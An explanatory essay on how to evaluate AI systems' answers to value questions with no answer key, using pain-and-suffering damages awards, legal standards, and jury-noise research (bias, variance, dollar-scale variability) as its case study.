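# Measuring AI accuracy on value judgments that have no ground truth

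## Fair compensation as a test question for AI

Measuring AI accuracy on value judgments means scoring a system's answers to questions about what is fair or worthwhile without a known correct answer to compare them with. Ordinary examples are an injured person asking a chatbot whether an insurer's offer is fair, or a voter asking whether a ballot measure is worth its cost. If two systems reply differently, nobody can look up the answer to find out which has better judgment. Compensation for personal injuries is a convenient test case because courts have to put a figure on pain and disability whether or not a correct figure exists.

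CounselStack's *Ayala v. Fortaleza* contains a New York appeals court's decision on fair compensation for a 61-year-old man who lost the sight in one eye in an accident. The trial court had already cut the award for his future pain and suffering to $950,450. The appeals court found this still too high and allowed $500,000, noting his age and that he would suffer no further physical pain. The two courts differed in their judgment of what was fair for the same injury, not in their arithmetic.

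Wages already lost, by contrast, can be calculated from payslips. If the man earned $1,000 a week and missed twelve weeks of work, he lost $12,000, and an answer of $15,000 is wrong. Future wages are harder because someone has to predict how long he would have kept working, but better information about his health and his trade should improve the prediction. Better information about the eye doesn't help in that way. Even if a doctor mapped the missing field of vision exactly and the man testified for a week about what he can no longer do, the court would still have no figure for the loss.

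### The kinds of damages

Damages are the money that a court orders one party to pay another for a wrong. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* defines economic damages as "objectively verifiable monetary losses", such as medical bills, lost earnings and repair costs. General damages cover pain, disability and other losses that have no market price. American statutes and courts often call these "non-economic damages", which the California code defines as "subjective, non-monetary losses".

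A court adds punitive damages to compensation in order to punish the wrongdoer and deter others. If one driver misjudges a bend and another rams someone on purpose, and both cause the same blindness, their victims should in principle receive the same compensation. Only the second driver is a natural candidate for punitive damages.

In an American civil trial, the jury usually sets the amount of damages. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3902. Economic and Noneconomic Damages* (2025), one of the state's standard jury instructions, jurors enter economic and noneconomic damages separately on the verdict form. Jurors may also have to separate past from future harm. In New York Courts' *Dispensa v Medical Diagnostic Imaging, PLLC*, where a man lost the vision in his left eye after a late diagnosis, the jury awarded $1,100,000 for past pain and suffering and $350,000 for future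 pain and suffering. Judges can then reduce an award or order a new trial, and appeals courts can review it again.

Sometimes a judge decides the whole award alone. New York Courts' *Cody v State of New York* concerns a man whose right eye was struck by a piece of metal. The judge set his pain and suffering at $450,000, awarded nothing for medical expenses or lost wages, and then deducted 30% for the man's own share of the fault, which left $315,000. The deduction is exact, but the pain and suffering figure, which was the entire award before the deduction, is not exact in any comparable sense.

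### How little the law fixes about the amount

Texas jurors must decide what sum, "if paid now in cash, would fairly and reasonably compensate" the injured person, according to Texas Bar Practice's *Personal Injury Damages* (2023). They answer in dollars and cents and must not compensate the same loss twice. The Ninth Circuit's *5.2 Measures of Types of Damages*, a model instruction for federal courts in the western United States, lists things to consider, such as the nature and extent of the injuries, disability, disfigurement, and pain, but doesn't assign amounts to them. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3905A. Physical Pain, Mental Suffering, and Emotional Distress (Noneconomic Damage)* (2025) explicitly states that "no fixed standard exists" and instructs jurors to use their judgment, the evidence, and their common sense.

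A passage from the second *Restatement of Torts* underlies these instructions, and the Judicial Council of California reproduces it in the notes to its instruction. (Restatements are summaries of judge-made law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, writes for courts to use.) According to the passage, a scar has no market price, and the only standard is "such an amount as a reasonable person would estimate as fair compensation". Damages are not the amount for which someone would be willing to suffer the harm, so they can't be set by asking what the man would have charged for his eye. The *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2026) will eventually replace the older text. The Institute's members approved its volume on remedies, which covers pain and suffering, in May 2026.

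Under this standard, the juror has to imagine the judgment of a reasonable person, who has no price list either. Texas courts quote the standard in a looser form, as an amount that a reasonable person "could possibly estimate" to be fair. "Could possibly" allows a wide range of figures, none more correct than the rest, while "would" suggests one figure or at least a narrow range.

In *Gregory v. Chohan* (2023), justices of the Supreme Court of Texas disagreed about how far evidence can determine the amount of compensation. A jury had awarded just over $15 million in general damages to six family members of a truck driver who died in a highway pile-up. Justice Blacklock announced the court's decision to order a new trial. His opinion, which only some of the justices joined, required a "rational connection, grounded in the evidence" between the injuries and the dollar amount, and repeated an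 earlier ruling that jurors can't "simply pick a number and put it in the blank". Justice Devine concurred in ordering a new trial but thought that no evidence could ever meet this requirement. If we could count suffering in units, he wrote, someone with a hundred units should receive ten times as much as someone with ten. But that "points to no particular amount" until we know what one unit is worth, and nobody can know that.

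Devine seems to be right about the amount. If a fair award is *k* dollars per unit, the evidence can at most settle the number of units, and *k* has to come from somewhere else. Blacklock himself conceded that the harm "transcends quantification entirely". His demand still has some force, because the family's lawyers had talked to the jury about the price of fighter jets and the value of artworks, and one can see that a figure based on fighter jets has no relevant basis without knowing the right figure. The ten-to-one ratio in Devine's own example can also be checked, since it holds whatever *k* is.

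In England, the Judicial College's guidelines give a bracket of general damages for each kind of injury. Temple Garden Chambers' *Publication of the 18th edition of the Judicial College Guidelines* (2026) announces the latest edition, which accounts for inflation and recent decisions of the higher courts. The lawyers Folan, Allchorne and Fuller (2026), in *18th edition of Judicial College Guidelines published*, put the inflation adjustment at around 8.26% and point out that the guidelines do not bind any court. The new figures are therefore earlier figures brought up to date. They give a lawyer a good idea of what courts award for the loss of an eye, but they don't show whether the earlier awards were fair.

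The New York judges who settled on $500,000 worked in a similar way, by comparing earlier eye cases. One was *Davis v. Board of Education* (CounselStack), about a 13-year-old boy who lost his left eye to a BB gun. Among other facts, the court weighed his 49 more years of expected life and his loss of depth perception, which makes driving difficult. Comparing cases this way can keep awards consistent with one another, but it can't show that the amounts are right.

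### How a benchmark works, and which step fails

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Its makers record the correct answer to each question in a key, and a program compares an AI system's answers with the key. When each question has a single right answer, the score is usually the share that the system gets right. When the answers are numbers, the program can instead average the gaps between the system's answers and the key. An answer of $12,500 for the lost wages, for example, is off by $500.

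Writing a test question about fair compensation for a lost eye is easy, and an AI system will readily answer with a number. But the test's makers have no correct amount to enter in the answer key, so the scoring rule can't be used to measure how far off the system's answer is.

Alexander and Kling (2026) observe in *Validity Without Ground Truth* that most evaluations of language models depend on an answer key, but that a growing share of the questions people ask these models have none. They write that "accuracy is undefined" for such questions. Whether this strong claim is right depends on which meaning of "accurate" one uses.

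Ground truth is an independently established correct answer against which a judgment can be scored. For the man's past wages, the payslips provide it. A target is the quantity a judgment is supposed to match, whether or not anyone can observe it. The number of coins in a sealed jar is a target for guesses, and once someone opens the jar and counts the coins, the count is ground truth. For the eye, the Restatement gives a target of sorts, the estimate of a reasonable person, but no observation can reveal the correct amount.

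A reference answer is the answer a benchmark uses in place of ground truth. Suppose 200 people each name a fair sum for the eye, and the median is $400,000. A benchmark can use $400,000 as its reference answer and score systems by how far their answers are from it. The calculation is the same as it was for the wages, so it is easy to forget that this reference answer reflects the opinions of 200 people.

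Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. If a system is given the eye case ten times and stays within a few thousand dollars of $500,000, it is reliable on that case. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. A quiz on the English guideline brackets might be a valid test of legal knowledge but a poor test of judgment about fairness, because a system could pass it from memory. Reliability doesn't guarantee validity, since a system that answers $500,000 for every injury, however minor, would be perfectly reliable.

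Without an answer key, evaluators have three main ways to score a system. They can compare its answers with what most people say, using a crowd's median as the reference. They can compare them with what experts say, such as the verdict of a panel of experienced judges. Or they can check whether the system's answers are consistent with each other, for instance whether it awards more for the loss of both eyes than for the loss of one.

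Each of the three has an obvious weakness. Alexander and Kling call agreement with human answers a weak substitute, because people are uncertain and a model could reason well and still give different answers. Using experts' answers reduces that problem only if the experts know something about fairness that other people don't, and not just what courts usually award. A model's awards can be perfectly coherent even if every one is ten times too high.

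### Why damages make a good test bed, and what may not carry over

The answer to a damages question is a number, so researchers can measure how far apart two answers are and in which direction. That number determines what an injured person has to live on and what a defendant has to pay. Researchers have also spent decades studying how people set damages, using experiments that show mock jurors the same case with one detail changed. For example, *Time is Money*, a fairly recent article in the *Washington University Law Review*, reports an online experiment in which 732 people watched a video-based case designed to test how the way lawyers ask for money affects verdicts. Researchers can give much the same materials to an AI system.

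Unlike most value judgments, fair compensation can be tested alongside a question with a checkable answer from the same case file. A tester can ask a system for a man's lost wages and for a fair award for his pain and suffering. If it gets the wages wrong, it may have misread the file, so its figure for pain and suffering deserves less weight.

Most of them don't have numeric answers either. Alexander and Kling mention choosing the option that suits a particular user and trading off competing values. Someone who asks whether to move an ailing parent into a care home wants advice, perhaps a page of it, and a tester can't take the median of 200 such pages. The tester could convert the advice to a score from one to ten, but then somebody would have to decide what a seven means. Checks on the direction of an answer transfer better to these questions because they don't require a number. If the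 parent's health gets worse, for example, the advice should presumably lean further towards the home.

Much of the dispute is also settled before anyone works out the amount of damages. The court has decided, or is assuming, that the defendant must pay, and the law requires the amount to be judged from the point of view of a reasonable person. The care-home question has no official point of view. A good answer may depend on what this family cares about, so two people with the same facts could rightly get different advice, and a benchmark with one reference answer per question would mark one of those answers wrong.

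## What "more accurate" could mean without a key

If one AI system suggests $400,000 for a lost eye and another suggests $900,000, calling the first more accurate means its figure is closer to the target. Lawyers and philosophers have given several incompatible accounts of what that target is, so the same figure can be close to it on one account and far from it on another.

### What an award could be aiming at

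Saks and Blanck (1992), in *Justice Improved*, define the "true" award as the average of all the awards that would result if courts tried the same case over and over. They were writing about mass torts, in which thousands of people sue over the same product and the courts can't try every case. In *Cimino v. Raymark*, for example, a federal court in Texas faced 2,298 asbestos claims. Juries set awards for 160 of the claimants, and the court extrapolated from those awards to the rest. This was faster than trying every case, and Saks and Blanck argued that an average can also be more accurate than a claimant's own verdict.

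Their reason is that any verdict is one draw from a large population of possible verdicts. The same case could have gone to another jury, or to lawyers who arranged the same facts differently. Stier (2007) likewise warns in *Jackpot Justice* that a single jury's verdict may be an outlier on a bell curve of possible ones. Saks and Blanck give the example of an experiment in which all the mock jurors saw the same antitrust case. The jurors' awards averaged $193,088, with a standard deviation of $181,951. If courts averaged four such awards at a time, about two-thirds of the averages would fall between $102,000 and $284,000. If they averaged 49 at a time, the range would shrink to between $167,000 and $219,000.

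Researchers can estimate this target simply by running more mock trials, which is a great advantage. But an average retains whatever error the juries share. Saks and Blanck cite a study of Cook County, Illinois, which found that Black plaintiffs received smaller awards than white plaintiffs in similar situations. They reply that averaging can remove such biases as well as random error. That works if Black and white claimants all receive one pooled award. But if a thousand juries hear one Black claimant's case, their average includes the shortfall, and this definition counts the reduced award as exactly right.

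The definition of accuracy also depends on which average is used. Bavli and Mozer (2019), in *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering*, adopt the repeated-trials definition for convenience and acknowledge that a median would be as reasonable as a mean. In their main experiment, the mean award for pain and suffering was $6.7 million and the median was $3 million, even after they capped awards at $100 million.

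The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer, although competent judges will disagree about it. He would not have accepted that any average of verdicts makes an award right. In *Law's Empire* (1986), which Bavli and Mozer mention in their note on what a correct award could be, he imagined a judge called Hercules with unlimited time and ability. Hercules looks for the principles that best fit and justify the legal system's past decisions, then applies them to the new case. On this view, the thousand juries in the last example were all wrong, which seems correct. Dworkin also did not accept that disagreement shows there is no right answer. If neither side has a winning argument, one should be uncertain, and concluding that no right answer exists takes a separate argument.

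Dworkin's thesis is much less convincing for amounts. The question in his running example in *Law's Empire* is whether a mother can recover any damages for the nervous shock she suffered after a road accident injured her family. Hercules could presumably also work out that two lost eyes deserve more than one and that race is irrelevant, but it's hard to see which principle would lead him to $500,000 for an eye instead of $480,000. Justice Devine's objection about the worth of a unit of suffering applies to Hercules too. Even if Hercules had a figure, he is imaginary, so a tester couldn't get it from him.

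*Placing a Price on Pain and Suffering* (Geistfeld, 1995) proposes that jurors derive the amount by asking how much a reasonable person would have paid, before the accident, to eliminate the risk that caused the injury. Suppose a machine has a one in 10,000 chance of blinding its user in one eye, and a reasonable user would pay $50 to remove that chance. Then 10,000 users would together pay $500,000 to prevent the one eye loss expected among them, so the award is $500,000. People make roughly this kind of choice when they pay extra for a safer car, whereas nobody has experience pricing an eye. The method also gives manufacturers a sensible incentive, because a company that expects to pay $500,000 per eye has reason to fit any guard that removes the risk for less than $50 a machine.

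But dividing by a tiny probability magnifies any uncertainty in the first figure. If the user would pay only $40, the award drops by $100,000, and few people have a firm idea of what they would pay to avoid a one in 10,000 risk. Geistfeld concedes that the data are limited but maintains that the results would be reasonably accurate. But they would be accurate only for someone who accepts the theory. A juror who thinks compensation should depend on what this man has actually gone through has no particular reason to care what he would have paid beforehand.

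Hans (2014), in *What's It Worth?*, takes the jurors themselves as the standard. She argues that jury awards express the community's judgment of what an injury is worth, and that the law leaves jurors free because it prefers that judgment to a formula. She quotes the jury scholar Harry Kalven, who wrote that there is "no reasonable man afoot in the law of damages" and that the jury must price the harm case by case. Hans finds community values even in the award for a whiplash injury, where jurors decide how much the person who did the harm should pay the person who suffered it. Her opponent Jason Solomon thinks that community values rarely matter to damages, because punitive awards are rare and "the only other category that is indeterminate is pain and suffering", but pain and suffering is a large exception.

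Hans's account makes it hard to say when a jury is wrong. If a verdict is the community's judgment, two juries from the same county that award $200,000 and $900,000 for the same eye are both right. If each verdict is only a sample of the community's opinion, the target is something like Saks and Blanck's average, which includes shared prejudices. But in the psychological model Hans developed with Valerie Reyna, jurors first judge whether the deserved damages are low, medium or high, and construct a number only when they need one. A community could then agree that the award for an eye should be high without having any view on the dollar amount.

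The remaining position is that there is no target. Devine came close to it, and so did Alexander and Kling when they called accuracy undefined. Some of the law's language supports them. A federal model instruction, which Bavli and Mozer adapted for their experiment, tells jurors that they are "not trying to determine value". Each of the other accounts also depends on choosing an average, a set of principles, a theory of compensation or a community, and no evidence settles that choice.

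Taken literally, though, this position implies that $10 for an eye is no worse than $500,000, and hardly anyone believes that. Courts order new trials when awards are plainly excessive or inadequate, which Bavli and Mozer read as recognition that some awards are better than others. In a more plausible version, the target is a range. All awards inside it are equally correct, and an award outside it is wrong by its distance from the nearer edge. This resembles the account of professional judgment in *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. According to Hai-Jew's *Book review* (2023), they place judgment between matters of fact and matters of taste and define it by "the expectation of bounded disagreement". If the target is a range, a tester could fault a system for answering $10 but perhaps not for answering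 $450,000 instead of $500,000.

### Bias, noise and the error equation

Suppose for now that a case has a single target *T*, known or unknown. Several judges give awards for the case, and *m* is the mean of their awards. The error of any one award *x* then has two parts:

*x* − *T* = (*m* − *T*) + (*x* − *m*)

The first part is the bias, which is the same for every award. The second is the award's own deviation from the mean. If one squares the errors and averages them, the products of the two parts cancel, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. What remains is the error equation:

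mean squared error = bias² + variance

The variance is the average squared deviation from the mean. *Noise* calls its square root, the standard deviation, "noise", and so writes the mean squared error as bias² + noise². Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that this equation is "completely trivial" but extremely important. The square root of the sum is the root mean squared error, which is in dollars again. Because the errors are squared, one award that misses by $100,000 counts as much as four that miss by $50,000.

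Of bias and variance, only bias depends on the target *T*. If the fair award for an eye turned out to be $200,000 higher than everyone supposed, every system's bias would change, but the variance of its answers would not. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, illustrates this with teams at a shooting range. Some teams' shots cluster tightly and others scatter. Someone looking at the back of the targets, where no bull's-eye is visible, can see which teams' shots scatter but can't tell which of two tight clusters is closer to the bull's-eye.

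A tester can also measure the average difference between two sets of answers without an answer key. This can show that one system awards $80,000 more than another on average, or that a change of wording raises a system's awards by that amount. But the tester can't tell from this difference whether the higher awards are better.

*Noise* divides variation in judgments into three kinds. Level noise comes from differences in judges' averages. The excerpt describes a study of randomly assigned American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. Pattern noise comes from judges reacting differently to particular cases, beyond their general severity or generosity. Occasion noise is variation in how one judge assesses the same case. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on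 different days.

A small invented example shows how the first two come apart.

| | Lost eye | Back injury | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | $400,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Judge B | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Case average | $450,000 | $350,000 | $400,000 |

Judge A's awards average $100,000 below the overall average and Judge B's average $100,000 above it, which is level noise. If the judges differed only in level, A would give $350,000 for the eye and $250,000 for the back. In fact A gives $50,000 more than that for the eye and $50,000 less for the back, and B does the reverse. This is pattern noise. As in the error equation, the squares add up, so 100,000² + 50,000² equals the average variance of the awards within a case. None of these calculations requires knowing a fair award.

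If Judge A came back to the eye case a month later and gave $440,000, the difference from the first figure would be occasion noise. If each case were judged only once, occasion noise couldn't be separated from pattern noise. For an AI system, the equivalent test is to ask the same question again in a fresh conversation. A system that always gives the same answer has no occasion noise, but a rival system may still give a very different figure.

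Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein don't apply the whole equation to questions like fair compensation. As Hai-Jew reports, they write that it "does not apply to evaluative judgments", because the idea of error depends on a true value. They still consider noise undesirable, even when the goal is a trade-off between values, but they don't add the variance to a bias and call the sum error, whereas Bavli and Mozer do add the two.

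### Comparing two sets of awards without knowing the target

Bavli and Mozer imagine a case in which the correct award is $100,000. One way of deciding it, repeated four times, produces awards of $0, $50,000, $150,000 and $200,000. Another produces $90,000, $93,000, $97,000 and $100,000. The scattered awards have no bias because their mean is exactly $100,000, while the clustered awards have a mean of $95,000 and so a bias of $5,000. Bavli and Mozer argue that the clustered awards may still be preferable. Under the error equation, the clustered awards have a root mean squared error of about $6,300, compared with about $79,000 for the scattered ones.

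That comparison uses the target, but most of it survives without one. In thousands of dollars, the variance is 6,250 for the scattered awards and 14.5 for the clustered awards. For any target *T*, the clustered awards have the lower mean squared error when

(95 − *T*)² + 14.5 < (100 − *T*)² + 6,250

The *T*² on each side cancels, and the rest simplifies to *T* < 721.05. The clustered awards are therefore more accurate for every target below about $721,000. Someone who doesn't know whether the fair award is $20,000 or $600,000 can still rank the two methods if they are confident it is no more than seven times the average of either set.

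By the same algebra, the cutoff for any two sets of awards is the midpoint between their means, shifted in the direction of the more scattered set's mean by the difference in variances divided by twice the difference in means. If the means are equal, there is no cutoff, and the less scattered set is more accurate whatever the target is. The farther apart the means are, the closer the cutoff is to the midpoint. If each clustered award were $45,000 lower, for example, their mean would be $50,000 and they would be more accurate only for targets below about $137,000. Someone unsure whether the fair award was $100,000 or $200,000 could then no longer rank the methods. The comparison is most useful for two AI systems that give similar awards on average but differ in how much their awards vary.

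The ranking also depends on squaring the errors. Suppose the fair award is $200,000. One of the scattered awards is then exactly right, and none of the clustered ones are. The root mean squared error is still lower for the clustered awards, at about $105,000 against $127,000. But the average size of the errors is $105,000 for the clustered awards and $100,000 for the scattered ones, so the order reverses. By this measure, the clustered awards are more accurate only when the fair award is below $190,000. (Bavli and Mozer checked their own results with both measures.) Squaring makes sense if one large injustice is worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount, which is a reasonable view but is itself a judgment about fairness.

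One set can also be only slightly more accurate than the other. With a target of $700,000, both sets have a root mean squared error of about $605,000, and the clustered awards' error is lower by less than $200.

### Whether variation is error

Bavli and Mozer tested whether jurors give more accurate awards when they learn what juries awarded in similar cases. Critics of this reform worry that the earlier cases will differ from the present one and bias the award. To weigh that risk against the benefit of less variable awards, Bavli and Mozer needed a measure of accuracy, which they say doesn't require a correct award to exist. They assume only that reducing variability is good and introducing bias is bad. By this measure, learning about past awards made jurors more accurate.

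In the second assumption, bias means a shift away from the average award people would have given without the extra information. Bavli and Mozer call this average the correct award, partly to keep the terminology simple. Although they don't think juries start out unbiased, they treat them as unbiased so that any shift counts against the reform. They describe the resulting estimates as conservative.

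That is true only if the starting average is correct or the shift happens to move it towards the correct value. Suppose that awards average $100,000, the fair award is $200,000, and information about past cases lowers the average to $95,000. Measured from the starting average, the squared bias rises by 25 (in thousands of dollars, squared). Measured from the fair award, it rises by 1,025, from 10,000 to 11,025, which is about forty times as much. In their worked example the variance falls by more than 6,000, so the reform would still reduce total error. A larger shift in the same direction might increase total error instead, and no one could tell from the awards alone.

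Their first assumption, that less variation is better, is more defensible than it looks. If awards move closer to their average and the average doesn't change, the mean squared error falls for every possible target. If the target is a range, the same change never increases the awards' average distance from it, but it may not reduce that distance either. For example, if any award between $300,000 and $700,000 is fair, a system whose awards vary between $350,000 and $650,000 makes no error, so reducing that variation would make it more reliable but not more accurate.

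This assumes that all the awards have the same target, but if Hans is right, they may not. Suppose people in one county have settled on $300,000 as fair for a lost eye and people in another have settled on $700,000. If each community's own judgment is the standard, a jury that awards its county's figure is exactly right. Moving both awards to $500,000 removes all the variation but makes each one wrong by $200,000. Whether variation is error therefore depends on whether the judges ought to agree, which arithmetic can't determine. Kahneman and his co-authors include this condition when they describe noisy judgments, in which "people who are expected to agree end up at very different points".

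There is good reason to expect agreement within a single court. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, argue that erratic awards are unfair because the law then treats similar plaintiffs, and similar defendants, differently. An injured man doesn't choose his jury, so it is unfair to him if another jury would have awarded twice as much, even if both juries' views are legitimate. Occasion noise, which is variation in one judge's answers to the same case at different times, is harder to defend. Two jurors may differ because they weigh pain and disability differently, but a difference in values doesn't explain why one system would give the same man $300,000 on Monday and $700,000 on Tuesday. A tester can count that inconsistency against the system without deciding which theory of compensation is right.

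But agreement alone doesn't make awards fair. Sunstein and colleagues note that punitive awards could be perfectly predictable and still too high or too low to deter wrongdoing properly. Bavli and Mozer quote two critics of building on past awards. Geistfeld writes that if courts have no method for finding the appropriate award, consistency may only ensure that "like cases are treated alike in that all involve inappropriate damages awards". Peter Schuck thinks that a system founded on earlier awards carries their distortions into later ones.

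Bavli and Mozer concede that if awards were extremely biased, reducing the variation around their average might under certain conditions be undesirable. They see no reason to assume that such a bias exists. But the awards alone wouldn't reveal a bias, so not seeing one is weak evidence that there is none. Geistfeld can at least look for bias, because his theory provides a target that doesn't depend on what juries have awarded. In Bavli and Mozer's example, the average award is $100,000. If the fair award were $700,000, scatter would account for less than 2% of the mean squared error. A court that gave every claimant the average would eliminate the scatter but still leave each of them $600,000 short.

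## How much human awards vary, and why the money scale makes it worse

Awards for pain and suffering vary widely even among people whose injuries are about equally severe. Sunstein and colleagues cite a study by Randall Bovbjerg, Frank Sloan and James Blumstein in which injury severity explained only 40% of the variation in awards. Avraham, in *Putting a Price on Pain-and-Suffering Damages*, ranks the study among the most important works on the subject.

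Not all of that 60% is noise. A boy of 13 will live with a lost eye for much longer than a man of 61, so a court has a good reason to award him more, even if a severity scale rates the two injuries the same. A field study can explain awards only by recorded facts, so the part it leaves unexplained can include sound reasons as well as luck.

### Predictable in logarithms, erratic in dollars

Researchers disagree about whether real punitive damages awards are predictable. *The Predictability of Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Goerdt and colleagues, 1997) found a strong correlation between compensatory and punitive awards in a year of jury trials from 45 of the most populous American counties, and again in 25 years of jury awards from California and Cook County, Illinois. *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, LaFountain and colleagues, 2002) found much the same relation in both jury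 and judge trials from 1996.

*Punitive Damages*, an article in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, covers 63 punitive awards of $100 million or more, nearly all of them by juries. The jury awards had no significant correlation with compensatory damages. This is limited evidence about awards in general, because a correlation that is strong across awards of all sizes can easily disappear among the few largest.

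Polinsky (1997) objected in *Are Punitive Damages Really Insignificant, Predictable, and Rational?* that the 1997 results are consistent with juries awarding punitive damages at random. If each jury multiplied the compensation by a random number, large punitive awards would still tend to go with large compensation, but two firms that had done exactly the same thing could pay very different amounts.

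Much of this dispute is about units. The 1997 study measured awards in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In base 10, $10,000 becomes 4, $100,000 becomes 5 and $1 million becomes 6. An error of 0.3 on this scale is a factor of two, whatever the size of the award. In dollars, the same error is $10,000 when an award that should have been $10,000 comes out at $20,000, but $1 million when one that should have been $1 million comes out at $2 million.

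A strong correlation in logarithms leaves room for very large errors in money. If the base-10 logarithms of awards have a standard deviation of 1, and the known facts of a case predict them with a correlation of 0.8, the typical remaining error is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. That is a factor of about 4 in money, since 10 to the power of 0.6 is about 4. If a lawyer predicts an award of $1 million, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that the actual award falls outside the range from $250,000 to $4 million.

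Real awards in Taiwan show the same thing. Judges there set damages for pain and suffering without a jury, a table or a formula. Chang, Eisenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Pain and Suffering Damages in Personal Injury Cases*, examined 323 awards from car accidents and medical malpractice. Medical expenses, the seriousness of the injury and other recorded facts explained 58% of the variance in the logarithm of the award. When medical expenses were 1% higher, the award was about 0.27% higher on average. The victim's income made no detectable difference, which is reassuring, since income presumably doesn't affect how much an injury hurts.

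The awards form coherent patterns, as Chang and colleagues conclude, but individual awards still vary widely around those patterns. The median award was $6,667 and the mean was $11,599. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve, which is roughly how Chang and colleagues describe the car accident awards, the median and mean imply a variance of about 1.1 in natural logarithms. The unexplained 42% of that variance corresponds to a typical error of about 0.68, or a factor of two. A victim with a predicted award of $6,700 could typically expect between about $3,400 and $13,200.

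The Taiwanese awards for pain and suffering were also larger when victims were more to blame for their own accidents, other things being equal. Few people would defend this pattern, and Chang and colleagues call it counterintuitive. They distinguish statistical predictability from predictability that makes legal sense. An AI system that learned this pattern from past awards could predict new ones better without judging fairness any better.

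Sunstein and colleagues accept that the logarithms of punitive awards are fairly predictable, but reply that plaintiffs and defendants "live in a world of dollars, not of log dollars". A firm that could lose either $500,000 or $5 million over the same conduct has a real problem, even though the two figures are only one unit apart on a base-10 log scale. Eisenberg and his co-authors can therefore be right about the pattern across cases even though the risk in any one case is as serious as Sunstein and colleagues say.

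### The same cases on three scales

Field studies can't show how much two juries would have differed over the same case, because no two real cases are identical. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) therefore gave many people the same written cases. The 1997 paper by Sunstein and colleagues summarises the same experiment less technically and develops its legal implications.

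The participants were 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, each paid $35. They read ten short cases in which an injured customer sued a firm. Each case had one version with a medium-sized firm and one with a large firm. In four of the cases, the victim's harm was also either more or less serious, which made 28 versions in total (6 × 2 + 4 × 4). Each participant judged one version of each case and assumed that the victim had already won $200,000 in compensation, so only punitive damages remained to be decided.

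One group of participants rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was, and another rated how severely the firm should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group named a sum in dollars.

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein expected these answers to build on one another. In their theory, bad conduct provokes outrage, outrage and harm together determine how much people want to punish, and people then convert that wish into dollars according to what would hurt the defendant. The results fit this theory well. More serious harm didn't change the outrage ratings, but it raised the punishment ratings slightly and the average award from $727,599 to $1,171,251. The size of the firm affected neither kind of rating, but the average award was $1,009,994 against large firms and $526,398 against medium-sized ones.

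Different groups of people agreed closely about which firms deserved more punishment. Across the 28 versions, the average punishment ratings of men and women correlated at .974, and those of Black and white participants at .975. The median correlation between groups was .99. But Sunstein and colleagues note that individuals within each group still varied considerably, which the averages hide.

To find out how much a verdict would depend on who happened to sit on the jury, they built artificial juries on a computer:

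1. For each of the 28 versions, they drew 12 answers at random from the people who had judged it on a given scale. They treated the median of the 12 as the jury's verdict, which gave them one set of 28 verdicts.
2. They repeated the draw with new juries, as if the same 28 cases had gone to trial again, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of verdicts.
3. To avoid relying on one lucky or unlucky pair, they produced 60 sets for each scale.
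4. They correlated every set with every other and took the median of the results.

They also compared the juries' verdicts with the median dollar award from everyone who had judged each version, and treated that median as the community's sentiment.

| Scale | Agreement between sets of 12-person juries | Agreement between sets of 30-person juries | 12-person juries' correlation with the community's dollar award |
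|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | .87 | .95 | .71 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | .89 | .97 | .77 |
| Dollars | .42 | .80 | .69 |

A correlation between repeated measurements estimates their reliability. If the juries differ only by chance, .89 means that about 89% of the variance in punishment verdicts comes from differences between the cases, and .42 means that only 42% of the variance in dollar verdicts does. The rest comes from which 12 people the computer picked for each jury.

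In one version of a case about a plaintiff called Joan, in which the firm was large and the harm serious, the median award was $2 million, but 95% of the simulated verdicts fell between $500,000 and $15 million. A firm could pay thirty times as much for the same conduct with a different jury. A few huge verdicts can also dominate a correlation calculated in dollars, which helps explain why the correlation is as low as .42. The juries would presumably have agreed better on a logarithmic scale.

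The last column of the table shows that juries that rated punishment from 0 to 6 predicted the community's dollar award better than juries that named dollar amounts, even though the punishment juries had never been asked about money. Even the outrage juries did slightly better than the dollar juries.

When repeated measurements correlate at .42, a single measurement should correlate with the value it estimates at only about √.42, or .65, which is close to the .69 in the table. The dollar juries answered the right question, but so erratically that much of the information was lost. The punishment juries did better because they answered reliably, even though their question was somewhat different and their ratings took no account of the size of the firm, which strongly affected awards.

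### Scaling without a modulus

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein attribute the problem to the dollar scale. A scale from 0 to 6 has a top, defined by words such as "absolutely outrageous", while dollars have a meaningful zero but no upper limit. Psychologists have long used such scales, called magnitude scales, in the laboratory, where S. S. Stevens and others asked people to assign numbers to the loudness of sounds or the brightness of lights.

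In those experiments, the researcher usually begins with a modulus, a standard item with an assigned number. Participants might, for example, hear a noise, learn that it counts as 5, and judge other noises relative to it, so a noise that seems twice as loud gets a 10. Without a modulus, people make up their own. Sunstein and colleagues give the example of one person who rates a stimulus 200 while another rates it 10. If the first person then rates a second stimulus 500, the other can be expected to rate it 25. Both judge the second stimulus to be two and a half times as strong as the first, and they differ only in the size of the unit they use.

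In symbols, if a person's private modulus is *m* and the strength of a case is *s*, the person's answer is *m* × *s*. Taking logarithms gives

log(answer) = log(*m*) + log(*s*)

On a log scale, the modulus therefore shifts all of a person's answers by the same amount, which makes it a source of level noise. The formula also explains why disagreement in dollars grows with the size of awards. If two people's moduli differ by a factor of three, they may award $10,000 and $30,000 in a minor case, and $1 million and $3 million in a serious one.

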